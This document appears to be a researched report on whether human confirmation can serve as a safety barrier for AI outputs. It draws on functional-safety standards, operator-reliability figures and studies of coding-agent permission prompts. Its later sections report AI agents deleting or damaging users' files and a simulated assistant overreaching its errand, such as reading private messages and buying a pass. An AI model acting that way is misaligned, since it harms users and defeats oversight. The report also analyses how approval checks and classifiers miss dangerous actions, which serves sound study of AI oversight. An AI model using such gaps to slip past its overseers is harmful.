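# Whether human confirmation can remain a safety barrier for the outputs of general-purpose AI

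## What does it mean to make a person the safety barrier for an AI system?

Human confirmation is a safety arrangement in which an AI system's recommendations take effect only if a person approves them. In this advisory pattern, the person serves as a barrier, meaning a measure that stops a fault from becoming harm. This lets an organisation use a system whose reliability nobody can demonstrate, because the person should stop any wrong recommendation.

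For a long time the recommendations were mostly of one fixed kind, such as an alarm or a forecast. General-purpose AI can produce many kinds of output, including program code, analyses and plans, often in volumes no one can read and sometimes at a level the reviewer cannot match. Engineers can use the vocabulary of functional safety to ask fairly precisely whether a person still works as a barrier under those conditions.

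### Functional safety and its barriers

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its protective functions working correctly when needed. For example, a factory robot's arm might be able to crush anyone within reach. A lighter, slower arm would reduce the danger by design, and a warning sign would reduce it by informing people. Functional safety covers protective devices, such as a scanner that detects someone crossing a line on the floor and a controller that then cuts power to the motors to stop the arm. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the protective stop and the emergency stop as examples of safety functions. The emergency stop already relies on a person to press the button.

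IEC 61508, the basic international standard in the field, defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". For the robot, the event is an arm striking a person and the safe state is a motionless arm. The definition also covers "other risk reduction measures" besides electronics, so a person can in principle be a barrier, and safety engineers do give human actions numerical credit, within limits. But the person, like the scanner, must then work on demand, which means on every occasion when the barrier is needed. For someone reviewing AI outputs, a demand is an output that would cause harm if accepted, and the detection rate is the share of such outputs that the reviewer stops.

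### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI systems

The main international guidance on AI in this field is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance and no requirements, but Ladkin points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that courts take such documents as a guide to how the profession sees its own practice.

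One of the two axes in TR 5469's classification scheme is the usage level, which depends on where the AI is used and on whether the function can make decisions automatically.

| Usage level | Where the AI sits | Automated decision-making |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-relevant system | Possible |
| A2 | Inside the safety-relevant system, for example in diagnostics | Not possible |
| B1 | Only in development, for example as an offline tool | Possible in the finished function |
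| B2 | Only in development | Not possible in the finished function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Not a criterion |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough segregation to have no effect on it | Not a criterion |

The other axis is the technology class. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. With Class II they cannot do so fully, but they can identify extra requirements and methods to compensate for what the standards lack. With Class III they can do neither. One system may contain several classes. For example, the software libraries underneath a neural network can be Class I, while the deep learning model on top is more likely Class II or III.

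Under the scheme in TR 5469, a person in the loop does not by itself make an unanalysable model acceptable. Making a system advisory by removing its automated decisions moves it from level A1 to A2. But when TR 5469 came out, no known set of methods would sufficiently reduce the risk of a Class III model at either level, or at B1, B2 or C. The existing standards are sufficient for every class only at level D, where segregation removes any effect on the safety function.

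TR 5469 also contains three architectural patterns for containing an AI component, which engineers can combine or use singly:

- A back-up built without AI, such as a simpler controller or a power-off, takes over when a monitor detects unsafe conditions.
- A supervision function holds the AI's output within limits that engineers have established as safe.
- Several redundant models feed a voter or aggregator. Egawa and Mariani, presenting a late draft, reserved this pattern for cases where neither a back-up nor safe limits exist.

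None of the three includes a person, and neither does the distinction between A1 and A2. The definition of A2 excludes automated decisions but does not require a human to make them instead, and its only example is diagnostics. It is reasonable to infer that a person must decide if the machine cannot, but the text does not state that a system can reach a lower usage level by only advising a person.

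The human barrier does appear elsewhere, in the clause on levels of automation, which describes a "supervisor" that validates or approves a system's decisions. The clause first presents technical controls for this role, but notes that they are sometimes infeasible, for instance where decisions are highly complex. Another option is a human who intervenes in critical situations or acknowledges the system's decisions, perhaps with the help of a simulator that shows the likely outcome of each choice. The clause also warns that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce the risk to a suitable level and can add new risks. In its example, an autonomous car is rightly driving cautiously on black ice, and a driver who has not noticed the ice makes the situation more dangerous by taking over because the caution seems pointless.

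### A human check with a shutdown behind it

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) develops an advisory design for hydrogen bunkering, the transfer of hydrogen fuel from shore into a ship's tank. Hydrogen has no colour or smell, ignites very easily and burns at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air. The worry is a leak into the closed room where the fuel line meets the tank.

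The last barrier in the design contains no AI. Dedicated sensors feed a conventional controller, which closes the valves and stops the pumps when hydrogen exceeds the 4% lower flammability limit. Operators can also trigger this emergency shutdown by hand. A shutdown is costly and disruptive, but operators have little chance to prevent one because ordinary sensors show only the current hydrogen concentration.

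The AI system gives the operators a forecast of how leaking hydrogen will spread. Seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of readings. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, then predicts the spread. If the forecast stays below the limit, the operators keep monitoring. If it approaches the limit, the display shows recommended measures, such as slower filling, water sprinklers or ventilation, and the operator decides whether to take them. If the actual sensor readings then exceed the limit, the shutdown triggers regardless of what the AI recommended or the operator did.

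On held-out experiments, the two stages together were off by an average of about 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen concentration, a large error when the limit is 4%. The model's uncertainty ranges were cautious, as those meant to contain 95% of the readings contained 99%. But they were nearly 13 percentage points wide on average, so the range shown to an operator could easily include values on both sides of the limit. The data came from a 5.8-metre test channel and simulations of it, and Flehmig and colleagues tested the models, not operators using them. Forecasts this imprecise should not be relied on to protect lives, and the design does not rely on them for that. An operator who trusts a bad forecast may bring on a shutdown that ventilation would have prevented, but that is roughly the full consequence of a human error as long as the shutdown works.

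To include the operator, Flehmig and colleagues had to go beyond the three patterns in TR 5469. They borrowed an extended architecture from earlier work, with a human supervisor and a component that monitors the AI. They also had to choose a usage level, and they chose D "based on our interpretation". Level C seems the closer fit, because its example in TR 5469 is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and the forecast is meant to reduce demands on the shutdown. The argument for segregation does hold for the shutdown itself, which works without any input from the AI. The choice matters because at D the existing standards suffice and the model may go on learning in operation, while at C a Class II model needs extra requirements and may learn only offline.

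### What changes with general-purpose AI

The hydrogen forecast in the bunkering design dealt with one hazard that had one measurable precursor and a known threshold. A few thousand lines of program code, or a maintenance plan for a chemical plant, can go wrong in ways that nobody listed beforehand. The faults also have no fixed signature. For example, a missing safety check is easy to overlook because nothing in the text shows its absence, and a wrong unit looks much like a right one. A reviewer of such code or plans has no "specific hazardous event" to guard against and is told only to find whatever may be wrong.

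This weakens the architectural patterns too. Supervision needs limits that somebody can state in advance, and an analysis has no obvious safe range. Redundancy needs outputs that a voter can compare, but two correct programs may differ in every line. The back-up pattern holds up best because there is nearly always a harmless null action, such as leaving the code out or not carrying out the plan. But it lacks a monitor to trigger the switch to that action. The advisory pattern for general-purpose AI amounts to the back-up pattern with a person as the monitor, so its protection depends on that person's detection rate.

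Ladkin criticises TR 5469 for treating AI as a kind of oracle, a model that holds knowledge and answers queries from conventional software. This description does not fit adaptive flight control, where the neural network is part of the controller and its output goes to the aircraft's actuators. The wording Ladkin criticises differs from the published clause, so part of the criticism may apply only to an earlier text. Ladkin's condition for systems that do work like oracles is more useful here: engineers must know which queries will arise and be able to argue that the model is accurate on them. Ladkin expressly leaves large language models aside. If the condition is extended to them, it looks very hard to meet, since people buy a general-purpose system in order to ask it things nobody planned for.

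If the operator misses a harmful hydrogen forecast, there is still a shutdown that works independently of both the forecast and the operator. A person reviewing a plan or a piece of code often has no comparable backup, so the first sign of a missed fault may be the harm it causes. Drivers monitoring driver-assistance systems are in a somewhat similar position. Ladkin recalls at least two fatal crashes in which a Tesla under Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver, whose job was to monitor it, did not react. The parallel is imperfect because a code reviewer has hours to react rather than seconds, but a fault in code is also harder to recognise than a truck across the road.

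Some researchers hope that measuring such systems will allow functional safety methods to apply to them again. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) links TR 5469 to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. It proposes that figures such as the rate of unsafe actions, and whether an agent's actions wait for confirmation, could serve as evidence in a safety analysis. This evidence would help, but it would not show what happens after the agent asks for confirmation, and asking protects people only if the person refuses harmful actions.

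### AI-written code and the unfinished successor

Suppose an engineer has a language model write the control code for the hydrogen shutdown. The AI now works only during development, which puts it at level B. The level is B1 because the finished shutdown acts automatically; it would be B2 if the function could make no automated decisions. Human review of the code doesn't change this, because the choice between B1 and B2 depends on what the finished function does. A language model is a deep learning model, so it probably belongs in Class II or III. When TR 5469 appeared, no adequate methods were known for Class III.

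TR 5469 may offer a way out. It allows engineers to treat some machine-learnt models as Class I if they can extract what the model has learned and validate it as ordinary engineering knowledge. By analogy, one could argue that AI-written code becomes ordinary code once competent people have verified it. That may be right, but it makes safety depend entirely on the reviewers again. It also weakens the reassurance offered by the bunkering design, whose last barrier was trustworthy because AI had no part in it.

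The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should replace guidance with requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group from the international committees for AI and functional safety is drafting it. The scope in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for Part 1, covers AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions, and so includes AI-written code. Progress has been slow. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which will contain examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's record for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In June the consultancy Reynolds & Moore was still teaching from a draft in *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026) and warning that the content might change. The uses listed there range from robotics to predictive maintenance and do not include code generation. In a conference abstract,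 the functional safety firm exida calls the path "longer than initially anticipated" and says crucial methods may still be undiscovered.

Not all engineers will wait to use AI in safety roles. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, observes that anyone who uses AI in a safety role today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk. Kindermann adds that people may some day have to explain why they did not use it.

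### The dispute

People disagree about how much a person's sign-off on AI-written work protects against harm. Some expect better tools to make the human check effective. AI reviewers could read what people have no time for, tests and proofs could reduce the part that needs judgement, and organisations could ask for approval only where a person can tell a good output from a bad one. The simulator that TR 5469 suggests for human supervisors is an early and modest version of this idea. Others think the human's role is already nominal, meaning that a person formally approves outputs but stops few or no harmful ones. On their view, if the tools catch the faults, then the tools are the barrier, and a safety case should credit them rather than the person. Much of the disagreement is over how many harmful outputs a person stops that the tools alone would have let through, which can be measured.

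## How much protection can a human check be credited with?

Chemical plants have long used people as safety barriers. Process-safety engineers conventionally assume that an operator who responds to an alarm makes an accident ten times less likely, provided the plant meets a list of conditions. A reviewer of AI output meets some of these conditions but fails the most important one, so the same reduction can't be assumed for AI review without separate evidence.

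### The operator's factor of ten

In layer-of-protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply this by the probability that each independent barrier fails. Rajeshkumar M. (2026), in *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, gives the example of a tank whose feed valve an operator closes by mistake about once in ten years. A low-level alarm sounds, but the response to it fails one time in ten, so the mistake gets past this barrier about once in 100 years. If the plant can tolerate this only once in 1,000 years, an automatic trip must reduce the frequency by another factor of ten. Without credit for the alarm response, the trip would have to reduce it by a factor of 100.

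The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also treats one failure in ten demands as typical of a well-designed system. If a company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps them under review, HSE accepts that one in a hundred may be achievable, but nothing better. For any alarm function claimed to reduce risk more than tenfold, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* applies the standard for automatic safety systems to the whole chain, including the operator.

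Other engineers doubt the figure of one in a hundred. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) put the limit for diagnosing and answering a critical alarm at about one failure in ten "or a little better", even with excellent working conditions. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013) calculates that the hardware alone would fail on 2.4% to 4.5% of demands in its examples, so even a perfect operator could not achieve one in a hundred.

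The evidence for the factor of ten is weaker than its wide use suggests. Under the procedure of Bridges and colleagues, experts can simply assign it if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, acts alone and can see whether the action is working. Some direct evidence comes from drills at three companies, in which operators carried out 12 different alarm responses a total of 98 times without a failure. But whoever ran the drill handed the operator a card describing the alarm, so the drills tested whether operators knew what to do and did it in time, not whether they would have noticed the alarm. A reviewer of AI output responds with a single click, and nearly all of the work is noticing that something is wrong.

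### Review of AI output against the same conditions

A human barrier must be independent of whatever caused the problem. Bridges and colleagues give operators no credit for correcting their own mistakes, because the cause, such as fatigue or a gap in knowledge, is probably still there. A person reviewing AI output may not be independent either, even when the AI made the mistake, because the reviewer often wrote the request. If the reviewer forgot to mention that a tank holds acid, the AI may plan for water, and the same oversight makes the error harder for the reviewer to notice. Reviewers also lose independence when they judge an output by the AI's summary of it.

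Reviewers may have more time than operators. Bridges and colleagues usually want the operator to finish within half the time the process takes to become dangerous, and want that window to exceed five minutes in a control room or ten out in the plant. They cite older nuclear data in which the chance of a correct diagnosis was 90% after 10 minutes and 99% after 40. A code change can usually wait until the next day. But this advantage shrinks as the number of outputs grows, and nobody can say in advance how long it will take to find an unknown fault.

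The largest difference between responding to a safety alarm and reviewing AI outputs is the signal. HSE cites industry guidance that a safety alarm should be obvious, distinguishable from other alarms and visible for as long as it is active. When such an alarm sounds, the operator knows that a response is needed and what it is for. A reviewer gets no such notice, because harmful outputs look like harmless ones, and must first work out which outputs need a response.

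Plant operators also fail when no alarm alerts them. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a failed level sensor kept the alarm from sounding while a tank filled. A separate switch, which should have raised another alarm and shut off the flow, also failed. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* puts the loss from the overflow and fire at £1 billion. An operator's response cannot be credited as protection if the alarm never sounds, and reviewers of AI output always work without an alarm.

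Errors are even harder to find in the output of general-purpose AI. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that someone checking a thermometer reading knows it is a temperature and can compare it with a standard. With AI text, the reviewer must decide whether a passage is a fact, an inference or a calculation before knowing how to test it. Omissions leave no trace in the text, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that in legal drafting a reviewer can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research.

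However, omissions may not be the main difficulty for people. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and did no better with objective errors. At those detection rates, the risk reduction factor is between 1.3 and 1.5.

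The written response to a safety alarm should be simple and the same every time. A reviewer's response, rejecting the output, is simple, but the reviewer has no written procedure for tracing a symptom to its fault. A checklist can provide one for familiar faults, such as a program that never checks who is using it. For other faults, the reviewer has to recognise a kind of fault that nobody described beforehand. Bridges and colleagues give no credit for "diagnosis of a novel fault situation", which they class as beyond layer-of-protection analysis.

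Training and validation transfer more easily. An organisation can plant known faults among real outputs, count how many the reviewer catches and remove the rest before anyone uses the outputs. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a standard statistical rule to calculate how many clean audits it takes to trust an AI drafter, and the same rule works for reviewers. A reviewer would have to catch 29 planted faults out of 29 to support a miss rate of at most one in ten with 95% confidence, and 299 out of 299 to support a rate of at most one in a hundred. Either result would cover only the kinds of fault that the organisation planted.

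Even if the request for approval counts as an alarm, it is a very poor one, because if 1% of outputs are harmful, 99 requests in 100 are false alarms. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* considers it inappropriate to credit a tenfold risk reduction where operators face floods of nuisance alarms without response procedures. Where nobody has shown that the alarm system performs acceptably, it recommends assuming that the protection fails in at least half of the cases where it is needed. A detection rate of 0.5 therefore seems a more natural starting point for an untested reviewer than 0.9.

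### How much harm gets through

The amount of harm that passes a reviewer depends on three quantities:

harm passed = N × e × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of outputs and e is the share that would cause harm if accepted, so N × e is the number of demands. The detection rate is d, and the risk reduction factor is 1/(1 − d), which depends only on the reviewer. Naito uses the same formula with different letters.

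| Outputs | Harmful share | Detection rate | Harmful outputs caught | Harmful outputs passed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 0.9 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Between the first row and the second, the AI becomes five times less likely to produce a harmful output but produces ten times as many outputs. The reviewer therefore faces twice as many demands (harmful outputs to catch) and, at the same detection rate, misses twice as many. Letting only one through would require a detection rate of 0.95. If the rate instead drops to 0.5, ten get through.

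An organisation may not notice the change because, as Naito observes, institutions see and respond to the errors that reviewers detect. The reviewer rejects nine harmful outputs in the first row and ten in the last, so a log of rejections would look almost the same while the harm rose tenfold.

How much protection a factor of ten provides also depends on how often demands occur. HSE measures reliability by the probability of failure per demand only for functions that a plant needs at most once a year, and uses a failure rate per hour for functions needed more often. In the tank example, the alarm response fails about once a century. A reviewer with the same factor of ten who faces 20 harmful outputs a month lets through about 24 a year.

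The formula has two weaknesses. It counts all harmful outputs equally, so a reviewer who stops nine minor faults and misses the one that would release chlorine still scores 0.9. It also gives a perfect score of 1 to a reviewer who rejects everything. A detection rate is of little use unless the organisation also reports how severe the missed faults were and how many good outputs the reviewer rejected.

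### Why rare faults are harder to catch

The last row of the table combines a better AI with a worse reviewer, and there is reason to expect the two to occur together. Reviewers partly choose how long to check, and Lijo models checking as a search. If a fault is present, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Reviewers who know the AI's true error rate and want to minimise total time lost check until another minute would save less than a minute on average. The share of outputs that still contain a fault after checking is then κ/(c − R), where c is the time later lost to a missed fault and R is the time to repair one that the reviewer finds.

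With Lijo's illustrative values of 5, 600 and 10 minutes, that share is about 0.85%. It stays the same as the AI improves, until the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops. Under this model, the reviewer in the example above spends about nine minutes on each output when 5% are harmful, and catches 83% of the harmful ones. When 1% are harmful, the reviewer spends less than a minute on each and catches 15%. The number of harmful outputs that pass review rises from about 1.7 in 200 to about 17 in 2,000.

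Higher stakes would change this result. If a missed fault did 100 times as much harm, the same reviewer would check for about 24 minutes and catch 99% of harmful outputs even at a 1% error rate. But the harm often falls on someone other than the reviewer, and a reviewer who overestimates the AI will check too little whatever the stakes. The model also assumes, optimistically, that enough time will uncover any fault.

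People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are actively searching for them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The risk reduction factor therefore fell from about 14 to about 3. Later experiments found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms and driving hazards.

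People could miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare because they see less well or because they become readier to conclude that nothing is there. The evidence favours the second explanation. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* likewise notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible, and that the effect has proved hard to reduce.

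The size of the effect for AI output is uncertain. The pooled experiments involved searching images, not reading code or plans. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias. The shift was also stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and reviewers of AI output seldom get such prompt feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and count more things as targets when targets become rarer. A fall in detection from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore illustrates what could happen, but no experiment has established it for reviewing AI output.

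Wolfe and colleagues found that a short block of trials with many targets and immediate feedback made people readier to report targets in the rare-target trials that followed. Planted faults could similarly help reviewers miss fewer rare faults, though reviewers would probably also reject more good outputs. For the same reason, a test session full of planted faults will tend to overstate how well a reviewer does on an ordinary day. An organisation can measure the detection rate more accurately by scattering planted faults thinly through normal work.

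### A second check that misses the same faults

The protection added by a second reviewer depends on how often they catch harmful outputs that the first has missed. If each reviewer misses 10% of harmful outputs and their misses are unrelated, only 1% gets past both, and the risk reduction factor is 100. If both reviewers catch the same 90% because the faults in the other 10% are invisible to them both, they still catch only 90% together, and the factor is 10.

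Nuclear engineers use a method called SPAR-H, which raises the estimated probability of a human failure when it follows another. A training course from Idaho National Laboratory (INL) in the United States explains that analysts choose the level of dependence between the two failures by asking whether the same crew is involved, how close together the actions are in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether there are any new cues. The results below assume that each check on its own would miss 10% of errors (P = 0.1).

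| Dependence on the first check | Chance that the second also misses | Result for P = 0.1 | Combined risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | 0.10 | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19P)/20 | 0.145 | 69 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P)/7 | 0.23 | 44 |
| High | (1 + P)/2 | 0.55 | 18 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10 |

These formulas are rules of thumb, but researchers have measured how well nurses catch errors. In a simulation trial with 82 nurses, published in March 2026 as *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, nurses checking alone caught 66% of the errors planted in medication tasks. Pairs who checked separately caught 78%. If the two nurses in each pair had missed errors independently of each other, the pairs would have caught about 89%.

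Experience made a large difference. Pairs of experienced nurses caught 83% of errors, close to the 86% expected if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. Among nurses in their first five years, a second check brought no significant improvement. Part of the reason was effort, since these nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. Adding a second check can therefore weaken the first, and none of the formulas in the table accounts for this.

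On hospital wards, the second check is seldom independent of the first. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 3,563 doses for which a children's hospital required a double check. Only 1% were checked independently. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse had first shared information that could influence the other. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards.

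The equivalent for AI output would be a second reviewer who starts from the original requirement, without seeing the first reviewer's verdict or the AI's explanation. The two reviewers may still share blind spots, especially if they have the same training. An organisation can test for this by planting faults, having both reviewers check every output separately and recording which faults each one catches. The added protection is the proportion of the faults missed by the first reviewer that the second one catches. The same measurement works when one checker is a machine.

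## Do people catch a dangerous action when they are asked to approve it?

When people get a long run of short approval prompts, most approve the dangerous one along with the rest. The best evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that write software and act on the user's computer, for instance by running commands or deleting files. Many coding agents pause before such an action and ask the user to allow or refuse it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so code review can't replace this check.

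### A planted command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the most direct test. Anthropic wanted to know whether "auto mode" could replace approval prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier (a language model that judges each proposed action) blocks actions that look dangerous and lets the rest run.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 and auto mode blocked 937.

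| Who checked | Dangerous commands stopped | Detection rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% | 1.2 |
| Classifier | 937 | 89.0% | 9.1 |
| Either one | 943 | 89.6% | 9.6 |

The testers reduced the frequency of harm by a factor of only about 1.2, while the classifier reduced it by close to the factor of ten that process engineers assume for an operator who responds to an alarm.

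Testers showed clear signs of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests to approve. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, since five out of six testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work. Part of the decline may also reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not report whether the organisers chose the moment of the swap at random, and if they did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

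With over a thousand testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The study's sponsor and setting raise larger doubts. Anthropic, which commissioned the study, sells a product that is more useful when it interrupts people less. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was ruined, and some may have reasoned that a throwaway environment could not be harmed. That would make people seem worse at catching dangerous actions than they are. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual.

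The experiment also lacks a false-alarm rate for either the classifier or the testers. The classifier probably didn't get its score by blocking nearly everything, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. The nearest comparison for people is that Claude Code users refuse about 3% of ordinary prompts. The testers refused the dangerous command four or five times as often, so they weren't responding entirely blindly.

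In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an outside developer, agrees that a classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

### What the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic's figures also show that adding human approval to the classifier would have stopped 6 more commands, leaving 110 that got past both. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and both stopped another 137.

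The classifier allowed 116 commands in all, and testers caught 6 of them (about 5%). If testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%), and a result of 6 or fewer would then occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Both probably missed some commands because those commands looked harmless. The formula nuclear engineers use for "high" dependence between two checks predicts that testers would miss 93% of the commands the classifier allowed, and they missed 95%.

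Adding the person therefore raises the risk reduction factor from 9.1 to 9.6. It would have risen to 10.5 if the person's misses were independent of the classifier's. With a count of only six, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, but even then the combined factor would be only a little over 10. For routine prompts like these, a safety case should credit the classifier and give almost no credit to the person.

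This result applies to people who saw every request, nearly all of them harmless. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The person then sees requests from an agent that has already had several actions blocked, and might check them more carefully. The experiment did not cover that case.

### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every action if nearly every action were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and that contrast is more suggestive of carelessness with permission prompts, though people can have reasons besides danger to reject a plan.

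Many actions run without anyone being asked to approve them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Some 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect, such as one that lets any Python program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Human confirmation does not reduce the risk of actions that skip the prompt, so its risk reduction factor for them is 1.

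*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. These reports can't show how often users catch dangerous actions, since people rarely report the accidents they prevent, but they suggest that users turn off confirmation more often than they misread a prompt.

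Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

The direction agrees with the experiment, but the gap is much narrower. If the experiment's miss rates had held here, the manually approved sessions would have contained about eight times as much harm, not 2.6 times. Developers may well be more careful with their own work than paid testers are with someone else's, but this sample isn't enough to tell. It contains only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, and the flagging may have picked out different kinds of session in the two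 modes. Users also chose their own mode, so the tasks may have differed. The 6.3% reflects manual approval as people really use it, probably including many of the broad rules described above, so it does not measure how someone who reads each prompt would perform.

Developers' own accounts are more favorable. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. About a third said they skim them, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they have become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

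People are poor judges of whether they have checked well enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people built small programs with a coding agent that sometimes planted a fault that the automatic checks missed. Participants failed to fix the fault in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

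Being a careful person does not seem to help much either. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more loosely. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The survey relied on volunteers describing themselves, so the exact percentages may not hold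 elsewhere, but it gives no evidence that awareness of the danger keeps people attentive.

Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a comparison gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

### Why players of an approval game did much better

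A public browser game produced far better results than Anthropic's experiment. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* invited readers to spend a minute approving or refusing a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players lost points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command, and each error froze the game for a few seconds. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats, which is a risk reduction factor of 3.

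Differences between the two tests could explain part of the gap in their results. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew that their task was to find them. Each tester in Anthropic's experiment encountered only one planted command in a whole session and had no warning. Rare targets are easier to miss, but rarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In search experiments cited by Caruso and colleagues, rarity raised the miss rate from about 10% to 30 or 40%, whereas the miss rates here are 34% and 86%.

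Players also blocked many safe commands. 45% of the time, they blocked a harmless command that clears out old build files, and 59% of the time, they blocked one that sets an internal source for software packages. A developer who refused that much ordinary work would get little use out of an agent. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Catching every threat was easier than it sounds, because an average play had about ten decisions and so only three or four threats.

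*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a smaller experiment whose setting falls between the game and ordinary work. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands, with no score or time limit. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, reducing the amount that got through by a factor of about 2.5. Excluding a harmless-sounding call to the airport, which most of them approved, they blocked 68%, almost the same as in the game.

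So people can do fairly well without being told to look for threats, if bad actions are common. But Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and participants had judged similar examples beforehand. It is hard to tell how much of their advantage over Anthropic's testers came from the frequency of bad actions and how much from the clarity of the prompts.

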